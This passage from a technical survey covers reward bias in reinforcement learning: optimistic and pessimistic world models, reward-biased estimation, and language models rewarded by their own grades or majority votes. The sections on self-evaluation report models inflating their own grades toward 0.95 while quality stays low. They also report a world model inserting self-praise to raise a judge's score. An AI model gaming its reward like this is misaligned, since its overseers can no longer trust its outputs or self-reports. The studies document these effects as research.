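The learned models also made optimistic errors. In a task where a robot arm must push a puck, the model predicted that the puck would move toward the gripper before the gripper had touched it. In the half-cheetah task, the model overestimated the chance that the cheetah would stay upright after tripping. Both simulators are deterministic, and the theory predicts no optimism in deterministic environments because $q^*(\tau)$ is zero for any sequence that cannot happen. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute the errors to the limited capacity of neural networks, which makes deterministic dynamics look random and so allows the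 objective to bias the model toward high-return outcomes. They suggest that predicting the puck will move toward the gripper may make exploration easier.

These are among the clearest illustrations of wishful thinking in a learned world model, and they match Byrnes's prediction about models trained on return. But on the drawer task, MnM-approx had more accurate and more stable value estimates than MBPO, even though MBPO's model was trained only to predict. MBPO's value estimates became very large early in training, and the researchers suspect that its policy had found errors in the model to exploit. MnM-approx also imagined only one step at a time, so its optimistic predictions had little chance to compound.

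## Biasing the model toward high or low return on purpose

The model's optimism in "Mismatched No More" followed from a derivation. Other designers make a model optimistic on purpose, because an agent that relies only on the data it has collected can stop exploring too early. When an agent cannot explore, designers sometimes reverse the gradient's sign to make the model pessimistic.

### How an accurate model can stop an agent from learning

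Suppose the warehouse robot can deliver parcels through two corridors and earns a reward of 1 for each successful delivery. Trips succeed 60% of the time through corridor A and 80% through corridor B, but the robot does not know these rates. This is a two-armed bandit problem, a repeated choice between two options with unknown random rewards. The robot fits its model by maximum likelihood, so its predicted success rate for each corridor is the share of past trips through that corridor that succeeded. It then takes the corridor with the higher predicted rate. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence, because the agent acts as if its estimates were certain.

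The robot first tries each corridor once. With probability 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%, the trip through A succeeds and the trip through B fails. The model then predicts a success rate of 1 for A and 0 for B, so the robot takes A. Further trips bring the estimate for A down toward 0.6, but it never reaches 0, so the robot never goes back to B. It loses an average of 0.2 per trip, even though its model ends up correct about the only corridor it still uses.

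If the estimate for B were too high, the robot would take B, record the failures, and correct it, but an estimate that is too low can last forever because it keeps the robot from making the trips that would correct it.

*Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) traces the theory of this problem to the 1970s. Mandl proved in 1974 that certainty equivalence finds the true model if any two candidate models make different predictions for every action in every state, because every action then helps to rule out wrong models. The corridors do not meet this condition, since a trip through A gives no information about B. Borkar and Varaiya showed in 1979 that without the condition, the agent achieves only closed-loop identification, meaning that its estimates settle on a model $\hat p$ that correctly predicts the results of the agent's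 final policy $\hat\pi$ but may be wrong about any other policy.

Let $p$ be the true dynamics and $J^*(p)$ the highest return that any policy can earn under them. The final policy is optimal for $\hat p$, and $\hat p$ is correct about that policy, so

$$J^*(\hat p) = J(\hat p, \hat\pi) = J(p, \hat\pi) \le J^*(p)$$

The best return available in the model is therefore never higher than the best available in the environment. This systematic bias toward pessimism about return arises under a purely predictive loss, but it comes from the agent choosing its own data rather than from the loss alone.

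### Reward-biased maximum likelihood

Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, countered this bias with one in the opposite direction. Their method, reward-biased maximum likelihood, chooses the model

$$p_t \in \arg\max_{p}\left\{\alpha(t)\,J^*(p) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)\right\}$$

and then acts optimally for it. This is the objective from the gamble example, except that the optimism weight changes over time and the return is the best that any policy could earn in the model.

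The weight must satisfy $\alpha(t) \to 0$ and $t\,\alpha(t) \to \infty$. Multiplying the objective by $t$ turns the average log-likelihood into a sum that grows with the data, and gives the return the weight $t\,\alpha(t)$. If the agent has stopped trying an action, the evidence against that action stays fixed, so a weight that grows without limit eventually outweighs it. If the agent keeps taking an action, the evidence about it grows in proportion to $t$. The weight grows more slowly than that because $\alpha(t) \to 0$, so the bias fades. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Hung, Hsieh et al., 2020) adds the weighted return to the summed log-likelihood instead of the average, so its weight on return must go to infinity, but more slowly than $t$.

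If the robot uses $\alpha(t) = 1/\sqrt{t}$, the return has a weight of $\sqrt t$ against the sum. With one failed trip through B on record, the most favourable rate $q$ for B maximizes $\sqrt t\,q + \ln(1-q)$. This gives $q = 1 - 1/\sqrt t$ and a score for B of $\sqrt t - 1 - \ln\sqrt t$. After 25 trips, B scores 2.39 and A, with its long record of 60% success, scores 3.12. After about 64 trips, B overtakes A at a score of 4.92, with a predicted rate of 0.875, and the robot tries B again. If this trip fails too, the robot waits until about trip 240 to try B a third time, and it keeps trying B indefinitely at longer and longer intervals.

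The proof that the method finds an optimal policy has two parts. First, the chosen model must score at least as well as the true one, so

$$J^*(p) - J^*(p_t) \le \frac{\log\text{-likelihood of } p_t \;-\; \log\text{-likelihood of } p}{t\,\alpha(t)}$$

If there are finitely many candidate models, chance can give a wrong model only a bounded advantage in log-likelihood over the true one. The denominator grows without limit, so in the long run $J^*(\hat p) \ge J^*(p)$. Because the bias fades, closed-loop identification still holds, which gives $J^*(\hat p) = J(p, \hat\pi) \le J^*(p)$ as before. Therefore $J(p, \hat\pi) = J^*(p)$, and the final policy is optimal. This argument requires the model to be right only about the actions the agent ends up taking.

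Later work measured regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with acting optimally from the start. Liu, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration Through Reward Biasing*, showed that for bandits the method reduces to computing a separate score for each option, as with the corridors, and that its regret grows at the best possible order. Mete and colleagues (2020) proved that in environments with several states, regret grows only with the logarithm of time. The weight on return in their proof depends on the gap between the best and second-best policies, which a designer would not normally know. Their simulations used a weight of $10 \log t$ instead, and the method still had lower regret than two established algorithms in three small environments.

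### Upper confidence bounds and Maximize to Explore

The better-known form of optimism is the upper confidence bound, or UCB, which Lai and Robbins proposed in 1985. It considers every model close enough to the best-fitting model $\hat p_t$ to be plausible and picks the one with the highest return. With $D$ for the distance from $\hat p_t$ and $C_t$ for the limit on that distance, the two methods solve

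$$\text{UCB:}\;\; \max_p J^*(p)\;\text{ subject to }\; D(p,\hat p_t)\le C_t \qquad\quad \text{Reward-biased:}\;\; \max_p\; \alpha(t)\,J^*(p) - D(p,\hat p_t)$$

UCB sets a hard limit on how far the model may depart from the data, while the reward-biased method penalizes the departure. *Optimistic World Models* describes the reward-biased problem as the Lagrangian form of the UCB problem. The reward-biased form suits neural networks better because gradient methods can optimize it without estimating uncertainty or enforcing a constraint.

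Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) use a similar objective in *Maximize to Explore*, subtracting $c$ times the summed prediction loss from the best return in the model. They stress that their method is not Lagrangian, because they fix $c$ in advance and never adjust it to satisfy a constraint. The optimism still fades because the summed loss keeps growing. If $c = 0.01$, the optimism weight relative to the average loss is 1 after 100 episodes and 0.01 after 10,000.

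Regret over $K$ episodes provably grows roughly with $\sqrt K$, so the average regret per episode shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes that the true model is among the candidates and that fitting past data well eventually leads to good predictions in new situations.

For experiments with neural networks, Liu and colleagues added the return-maximizing model gradient to MBPO and changed nothing else. The new agent did better than MBPO on tasks where a simulated robot earns a reward only when it reaches a target speed. This version's objective combines return, at a constant weight, with an average log-likelihood, so its optimism does not fade, although the theory requires it to.

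An agent can also explore without an optimistic model. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, Foster, Golowich and colleagues (2022) study an algorithm that chooses actions by weighing the reward it may lose against the information it may gain. They found that adding optimism to the estimates does not improve the algorithm when the measure of estimation error is symmetric, meaning that swapping the estimated and true models leaves the error unchanged. Optimism can improve it drastically when the measure is asymmetric, as is common in reinforcement learning.

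### Optimistic World Models

*Optimistic World Models* brings the 1982 idea to Dreamer-style agents. It adds one loss to the usual training of the transition model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{opt}} = -\alpha\sum_{\ell} A_\ell\,\log p_\phi(s_{\ell+1}\mid s_\ell,a_\ell)\; -\; \kappa\sum_{\ell}\mathcal{H}\big(p_\phi(\cdot\mid s_\ell,a_\ell)\big)$$

The sums run over imagined steps. The advantage $A_\ell$ is the predicted return minus the critic's estimate, scaled by the recent spread of returns so that the same $\alpha$ can work across many tasks. The first term applies the return-maximizing gradient to the model. The second rewards entropy $\mathcal{H}$ in the model's predictions, which keeps them from collapsing to a single outcome.

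Mete and colleagues used a constant $\alpha$ of 0.0001 in every task. They tested the agent on Atari100K, a benchmark of 26 games that allows about two hours of play per game. A human-normalized score of 0% matches random play, and 100% matches a human player. The headline result is a rise in the mean score from 97.45% for DreamerV3 to 152.68% for the optimistic version, but two games account for about 97% of this gain:

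| Atari100K result | DreamerV3 | Optimistic DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over 26 games | 97.45% | 152.68% |
| Mean without Krull and Up N Down | 70% | 72% |
| Median over 26 games | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Krull, mean score | 8,320 | 16,816 |
| Krull, interquartile mean | 8,737 | 7,213 |
| Up N Down, mean score | 24,954 | 91,717 |
| Up N Down, interquartile mean | 14,107 | 69,470 |

The interquartile mean averages only the middle half of the results. It fell in Krull, so a few unusually high scores must have produced the higher mean. The score in Up N Down rose on both measures. Across the benchmark, the optimistic agent had a higher mean score in 14 games and a lower one in 11, and both agents scored zero in Freeway. STORM, another world-model agent, improved from 75.90% to 80.68% when trained with the same loss.

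Optimism should help most where rewards are sparse, since an agent that has rarely been rewarded has little incentive to try new behavior. The results partly support this. In the detective game Private Eye, the mean score rose from 894 to 1,676 and the interquartile mean from 147 to 1,298, although the median stayed at 100. In longer training, the optimistic agent earned nearly twice DreamerV3's score in Private Eye and matched its score in Montezuma's Revenge with less data. On a task where a two-link arm must swing itself upright for a rare reward, the mean score more than doubled but stayed far below the maximum of 1,000, rising from 8.4 to 34.6 when the agent received positions and speeds and from 14.2 to 38.6 when it received images.

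Too much optimism ($\alpha = 0.1$) made performance collapse on a sparse-reward version of balancing a pole on a cart. Performance also fell when Mete and colleagues removed the entropy term, so the gains do not come from optimism alone. They report game scores but not the gap between predicted and measured returns, so their results don't show how optimistic the successful models became.

The neural-network version also differs from the 1982 method in which predictions it makes more optimistic. Kumar and Becker's objective contains the best return that any policy could earn in the model, so it can raise the estimate for corridor B while the robot still prefers A. The gradient in *Optimistic World Models* uses sequences generated by running the current policy in the model. If the policy almost never takes B in those sequences, the gradient hardly changes the prediction for B and mainly makes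 the model more optimistic about A.

### When experience corrects the optimism

Deliberate optimism works because it leads the agent to test its own errors, but only if the agent can collect the missing data and keeps training its model on that data.

The agent also has to survive the test. The 2020 regret proof assumes that under any policy the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite average time, which excludes a robot that can fall down a staircase and break. *Maximize to Explore* assumes that every episode starts in the same state. Under either assumption, a bad experiment loses only a limited amount of reward, and the agent can keep learning.

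Finally, the weight on optimism, $\alpha$, has to decline over time. If the robot keeps $\alpha$ at 0.1 forever, it learns that B is better but still makes about 3% of its trips through A, because the model's predicted rate for A climbs to about 90% each time the record on A becomes thin enough. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, this share falls to about 3 trips in 100,000, but a robot that starts with the unlucky record of one failure in B would need about 76,000 trips before trying B again. With a constant weight, reducing the permanent bias therefore slows exploration, whereas a suitable declining weight eventually avoids both problems. Mete and colleagues acknowledge that a constant is probably too simple and suggest adapting the weight to the agent's experience.

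### Training the model against the policy

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset, often because exploration would be expensive or dangerous. An optimistic error about an untried action then has no remedy, while a pessimistic one costs little, since the agent could not have gathered the evidence anyway. Rigter and colleagues therefore train the transition model to lower the policy's predicted return. Their method, RAMBO, minimizes

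$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \lambda\, J(p_\phi,\pi_\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\big[\log p_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\big]$$

with $\lambda = 0.0003$ in most of their runs. Apart from the sign of the first term, this is the optimistic objective. The program first fits the model to the data by likelihood alone. It then alternates between 1,000 updates that improve the policy and value function and 1,000 updates that turn the model against the policy.

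RAMBO approximates a game in which the policy maximizes return under the worst model that still fits the data. Earlier theory shows that, with high probability, the policy's return in this worst model is no higher than its true return. RAMBO replaces the exact limit on the model's fit with a fixed weight, so this guarantee does not directly apply to the algorithm.

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets on which 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. Over 12 datasets of simulated walking and running, RAMBO's scores added up to 826.2, the highest total among the methods in their 2022 comparison. Without adversarial updates the total was 694.4. However, the higher figure takes the best of three settings for each dataset, and one of those settings has $\lambda = 0$. A comparison that keeps imagined sequences at five steps shows a smaller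 difference:

| Dataset | $\lambda = 0.0003$ | $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total over 12 datasets | 740.1 | 684.2 |
| Hopper, medium | 92.8 | 47.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 93.5 | 36.7 |
| Walker2D, medium-replay | 62.1 | 85.0 |
| Walker2D, medium-expert | 31.7 | 50.8 |

Pessimism greatly helped the hopping robot but seemed to hurt the two-legged walker, though the walker's scores varied widely between seeds. The study used 18 datasets, including six mazes, and on eight of them the best setting had no adversarial term. When $\lambda$ was too high, training could become unstable and value estimates extremely negative, whereas a return-maximizing gradient would push the estimates up.

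In the mazes, a simulated four-legged robot earns a reward only for reaching a goal. RAMBO's total score there was 67.0, compared with 45.8 without adversarial updates and 378.0 for the best model-free method. Rigter and colleagues mention a possible explanation, which is that model-based agents are too aggressive and run into walls.

Planning for the worst plausible model can also make an agent too cautious. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, object that a worst-case method considers only one bad model and ignores how likely the alternatives are. Their method keeps a probability distribution over possible dynamics. At each step it draws $N$ candidates, ranks them by the value of the outcomes they predict, and uses the $k$th worst. With ten candidates, $k = 1$ uses the most pessimistic prediction and $k = 10$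 the most optimistic, so the same procedure can bias the agent in either direction. The method does not penalize the agent when candidates predict different but equally good next states. Guo and colleagues report clearly better results than earlier methods on 9 of 18 D4RL datasets and competitive results on the rest, without tuning the settings for each task.

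## Language models trained on their own judgments

A robot's world model and policy usually have separate parameters, so a programmer can keep the policy's gradient out of the model. A language model can use the same parameters to write an answer, estimate whether the answer is right, and give it a grade that serves as the reward. Training that makes highly graded answers more likely may therefore also change how the model grades.

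Here the policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the language model, which writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The answer receives a reward $R$, and the policy gradient weights the answer by $R - b$, where the baseline $b$ is often the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. The gradient treats $R$ as a constant, as if it were inside a stop-gradient. But if the parameters $\theta$ help compute the reward, an update can still change later rewards.

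| Source of the reward | Parameters the reward gradient changes | Do they also compute the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| External check, such as a test suite | The policy's, $\theta$ | No |
| Frozen learned judge | The policy's, $\theta$ | No |
| Judge updated along with the policy | The policy's, $\theta$, while the judge may have its own loss | Only if judge and policy share parameters |
| The model's own confidence or majority vote | The policy's, $\theta$ | Yes |

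### When the grade is the reward

The simplest test is to make the model's grade of its own work the whole reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles. In two versions of the experiment, the model received the same instructions to answer and then grade its answer between 0 and 1. The reward was that grade in one version and a measure of the answer's quality in the other.

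When Llama was rewarded according to its own grades for its summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05. A control model that gave no grades and learned from measured quality reached about 0.20. Grades for summaries exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so the models were overconfident even without an incentive to inflate their grades. A model can still learn the task while inflating its grades, as Mistral did in arithmetic, where it reached an accuracy of 0.75.

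The policy gradient accounts for the difference between the two versions. The model now writes an answer $y$ and a grade $q$, so the gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(q \mid x, y)\big)\big]$$

If $R = q$, the term for the grade makes high grades more likely whatever the answer, just as a return-maximizing gradient inflates a reward model's predictions. If $R$ is measured quality, the reward does not depend on the grade once the model has written its answer. The term for the grade then averages to zero, because the expected gradient of a log-probability is zero. Training therefore neither inflates nor corrects the grade, which is consistent with the overconfidence that remained.

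### One model as writer and judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used self-assigned scores less directly. They first trained Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and on examples of how to evaluate answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one out of 5. Direct preference optimization (DPO) made the best-scoring answer more likely relative to the worst-scoring one. After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%.

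The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs after the two rounds, up from 78.7%. DPO trained it on answers rather than scores, so nothing directly pushed it to give higher scores. But the average length of its answers more than doubled, and evaluators tend to rate longer answers more highly. Yuan and colleagues left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own scoring.

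Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this kind of training on school mathematics, where an answer key exists. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote answers and judged them without seeing the key, and Zhou used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but only 20% were correct, about the same as before. A control run used the same algorithm and data but replaced the model's verdicts with the answer key. Accuracy then rose by 3 percentage points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed.

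Since the judge and the writer were the same model, the judge might have become more lenient during training. To check, Zhou gave wrong answers from before and after training to a frozen copy of the original judge. It accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. Much of the inflation therefore came from answers that exploited the judge's existing errors, which can also happen with a fixed judge.

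Making the judge commit to its own solution before using the proposed answer cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1.2%. When Zhou used the new verdicts as the reward, self-training did not bring the problem back. The original failure also depended on low accuracy. Zhou had suppressed the model's written reasoning to make it err more often, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. With reasoning allowed and a starting accuracy of 84%, the gap was only about 9 points.

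A separate judge can keep learning without rewarding itself. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, train one model to write difficult tasks and another to solve them. The judge stays frozen while these two learn from its scores, and then updates its own parameters $\psi$ to lower a predictive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(h_\psi(x,y^+) - h_\psi(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

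Here $h_\psi$ is the judge's score, $\sigma$ converts a difference in scores into a probability, and $y^+$ is the answer that should be better. Raising every score by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not reward the judge for scoring all answers higher.

The order of each pair comes from how the program produced the answers. For example, it assumes that an answer assembled from solved subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt. This is usually plausible, but nobody checks each case, so the judge's targets are less reliable than an answer key. The system improved for at least ten rounds, while comparison methods got worse after two. It also did better overall than a version with a frozen judge. *Cooper* (2025) uses more reliable targets, updating the reward model with the help of rule-based checks that identify correct answers with high precision.

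The problem also affects language models that serve as world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts what an agent will observe after acting. When a judge model scores these predictions during reinforcement learning, the world model can learn to insert praise of itself into them, which raises its score without making them more accurate. The developers therefore base part of the reward on exact checks, which self-praise does not affect.

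### Voting on the right answer

A model can also reward itself without grading anything. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) has a model answer each question 64 times and treats the most common answer as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained this way on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, without seeing the solutions. Its accuracy on those same problems rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

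At the start of training, the most common answer was correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's mistakes were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of all answers. Even when that answer was wrong, most other wrong answers differed from it and so correctly earned a reward of 0.

This protection disappears as training makes the answers agree. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) shows that fully optimizing the reward from one vote multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty for departing from the previous policy. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, three such updates raise this share to 80%, 92% and 97%. The reward also rises, while accuracy falls to at most 3%. If the majority answer had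 been right, the same updates would have raised accuracy to 97%. In actual training, each update moves the model only part of the way, but in the same direction.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) followed the process for longer, on 17,398 mathematics problems. At first the model improved as fast as one trained with the true answers. Its accuracy on other problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps. The self-assigned reward then jumped, accuracy collapsed, and the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that, on a science question, correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose but gives 0 as its final answer. All its attempts end in 0, so they agree perfectly and earn the full reward.

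Shafayat and colleagues also stored the original model's majority answers before training and used them as fixed labels. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable to that of the voting method. The stored labels were no more accurate than the first votes, and a wrong label would still reinforce a wrong answer. But the model could no longer earn a reward by giving the same answer to every question, because training couldn't change the labels.

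He et al. compared majority voting with four rewards for confidence, and all five eventually reduced accuracy. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led to repetition. With majority voting, training stayed stable on sets of up to 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) derives a size threshold of this kind from how learning on one problem affects others.

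Training on a small set of problems can improve a model even when its majority votes are wrong. He et al. chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always incorrect, and training on them still improved its results on two other benchmarks. Those gains cannot have come from learning the right answers to the 32 problems.

Two models can also label each other's answers, so that neither sets its own reward. In *Co-RL* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model trained this way avoided the late collapse. By the end of training, each scored about 22 percentage points higher on a mathematics benchmark than it did with TTRL.

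Self-assigned rewards can also work when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He et al. trained a model to solve puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target, and had it check its own arithmetic. The accuracy of these checks fell at around step 200 as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. Success depended on how well the model could follow instructions. A small base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

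### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's beliefs more accurate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model give an answer and a confidence $q$ that the answer is right. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, their method, RLCR, uses the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is $2pq - q^2$. Its slope in $q$ is $2(p - q)$, so training raises a confidence that is too low and lowers one that is too high. The same policy gradient therefore affects the stated confidence in three different ways:

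| Reward | Average reward | Effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The stated confidence | $q$ | Pushes it to 1 |
| Correctness | $p$ | No systematic push |
| Correctness minus the Brier score | $2pq - q^2$ | Pushes it to $p$ |

Since the model also chooses the answer, it could become perfectly calibrated by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. RLCR does not reward this, because an answer with probability $p$ of being right, stated with confidence $p$, receives an average reward of $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Log loss is also proper, but it would be a poor substitute for the Brier score here. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would receive 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would receive an average of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$.

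Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They compared RLCR with ordinary training on correctness, and with a separate classifier trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other datasets |
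|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The classifier learned by prediction and RLCR by reinforcement, but both learned from checked answers, and both ended up far better calibrated than the model rewarded only for correctness. In Zhou's experiment, DPO made wrong answers more convincing when the model supplied the preference labels, even though DPO fits those labels with a loss much like a classifier's. What determines the reward or label therefore matters more than whether the algorithm counts as prediction or reinforcement learning.

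RLCR also shows that Byrnes's condition is too broad. RLCR meets the condition because training updates the model to raise a reward that depends partly on the model's own stated confidence. But a more favourable belief raises the reward only if the outcome supports it, whereas wishful thinking requires a reward that rises with the favourable belief itself.

### Forecasts scored by real events

Forecasting also removes the model's control over the outcome. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model read news headlines and stated a probability, and its reward was minus the squared difference between that probability and the outcome.

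Their first attempts produced extreme forecasts despite this proper reward. They used a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several forecasts per question, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and a group contains the forecasts 0 and 0.1. The forecast of 0.1 has the better average score, because the forecast of 0 loses heavily when the event happens. But dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of that loss, so whichever forecast scores higher on a given outcome gets +1 and the other gets −1. The forecast of 0 scores higher 90% of the time, so training moves toward it.

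*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows mathematically that this division pushes models toward overconfidence and that removing it leaves the gradient approximately unbiased. In Turtel and colleagues' experiments, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90% with the division, compared with 7.9% without it. This error differs from wishful thinking because it makes likely events look certain and unlikely ones look impossible, whether or not they are desirable. Still, a grounded reward is not enough if the algorithm distorts it when computing parameter updates.

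The best version used an algorithm without the division and combined seven forecasts per question. On 1,265 later questions it had a Brier score of 0.190 and a calibration error of 0.062, compared with 0.202 and 0.093 for OpenAI's much larger o1. Market prices were still better, at 0.151 and 0.043.

Newer forecasters also learn to look for their own evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that searches the web, with filters to exclude anything published after the forecast date. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, and it scored 0.254 on 265 questions, only slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. If the score is calculated as in Turtel and colleagues' study, always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than both.

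The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model on a single outcome can teach it to rationalize that outcome. An event with a 20% chance sometimes happens, and the reward then favours whatever reasoning made it seem likely. Real outcomes provide a reliable check on forecasts only when averaged over many questions.

The record of an agent that searches also alternates between the agent's own words and text from the environment. *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment that scores forecasts once real events have occurred, leaves the search results out of the policy loss because the agent did not write them. If the loss included them, the gradient would make the model more likely to predict the search results that had preceded high rewards. The model's expectations about what a search will find would then be biased toward those results, even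 though the final score would still depend on real events.

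## Overestimates that remain when every loss is predictive

An agent whose world model and value function are trained only to match targets can still expect more reward than it gets, even though it should have no systematic bias toward reward if Byrnes's claim is right. The agent uses its predictions to choose actions, which favours predictions that happen to be too high, and its actions determine the data it learns from.

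### The highest of ten noisy estimates

Suppose the warehouse robot can choose among ten equally good corridors, each with a true value of 0. It estimates each value from past trips, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 1. No single estimate is biased, but the robot takes the corridor with the highest one. If $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, then all ten estimates are below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^{10}$. The average of the highest estimate is therefore

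$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat v_i\big] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\frac{d}{dx}\Phi(x)^{10}\,dx \approx 1.54$$

On average, the robot expects 1.54 and gets 0. Its highest estimate is above 0 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, so it almost always expects too much.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased, because selection causes the disappointment. One of the paper's examples compares three options whose estimates have errors of the same size as the robot's. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. The original simulation contained an error, so the figures below come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction.

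| Distance between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good, which is also when the choice matters least. A large gap between expected and actual reward therefore doesn't prove that the decision was bad.

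Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates by Bayesian methods before comparing them. If true values vary around a mean $m$ with variance $\tau^2$, and the errors have variance 1, an estimate $x$ becomes

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+1}\,(x - m)$$

For the ten corridors, $\tau^2$ is 0, so every adjusted estimate is 0 and no disappointment remains. The adjustment requires knowing how much the true values vary.

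New experience also reduces the overestimate. The error comes from choosing the corridor with the highest estimate, and the next trip through that corridor gives a measurement that did not influence the choice. If the robot averages 100 equally noisy measurements of each corridor, the highest average is only about 0.15 too high.

### Q-learning puts the maximum into the target

In Q-learning, the maximum is part of the training target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. If the next state has ten equally good actions with the errors above, the target is too high by $0.9 \times 1.54 = 1.39$ on average. The update passes this excess to the previous state's value estimates, which then inflate the targets of the states before it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this as a feedback loop. If errors of the same size persisted in every state, the average excess $b$ would settle at about 14,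 the solution of $b = 0.9\,(b + 1.54)$, even in an environment with no rewards.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves that estimation errors from any source, not just random outcomes, can cause overestimates. Suppose the $m$ actions in a state have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates average to zero across the actions but have a mean square of $C$. The highest estimate is then too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. With ten actions and $C = 1$, the smallest possible excess is 1/3, which occurs when nine estimates are 1/3 too high and the tenth is 3 too low.

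Q-learning is a counterexample to the claim that only return-maximizing gradients cause overestimates, if that claim covers value functions. Its loss is a squared error, usually with a stop-gradient around the target, so no return-maximizing gradient reaches the value function. Training still biases the value function upward because the bootstrapped target takes the maximum over estimated action values, which tends to select overestimates. The transition model, if the agent has one, is unaffected.

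The standard remedy separates choosing from evaluating. According to *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021), Thrun and Schwartz described the overestimation in 1993, and van Hasselt introduced double Q-learning in 2010. The agent learns two independent sets of estimates, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$, picks the best action according to one and looks up its value in the other:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q^B\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q^A(s',a')\big)$$

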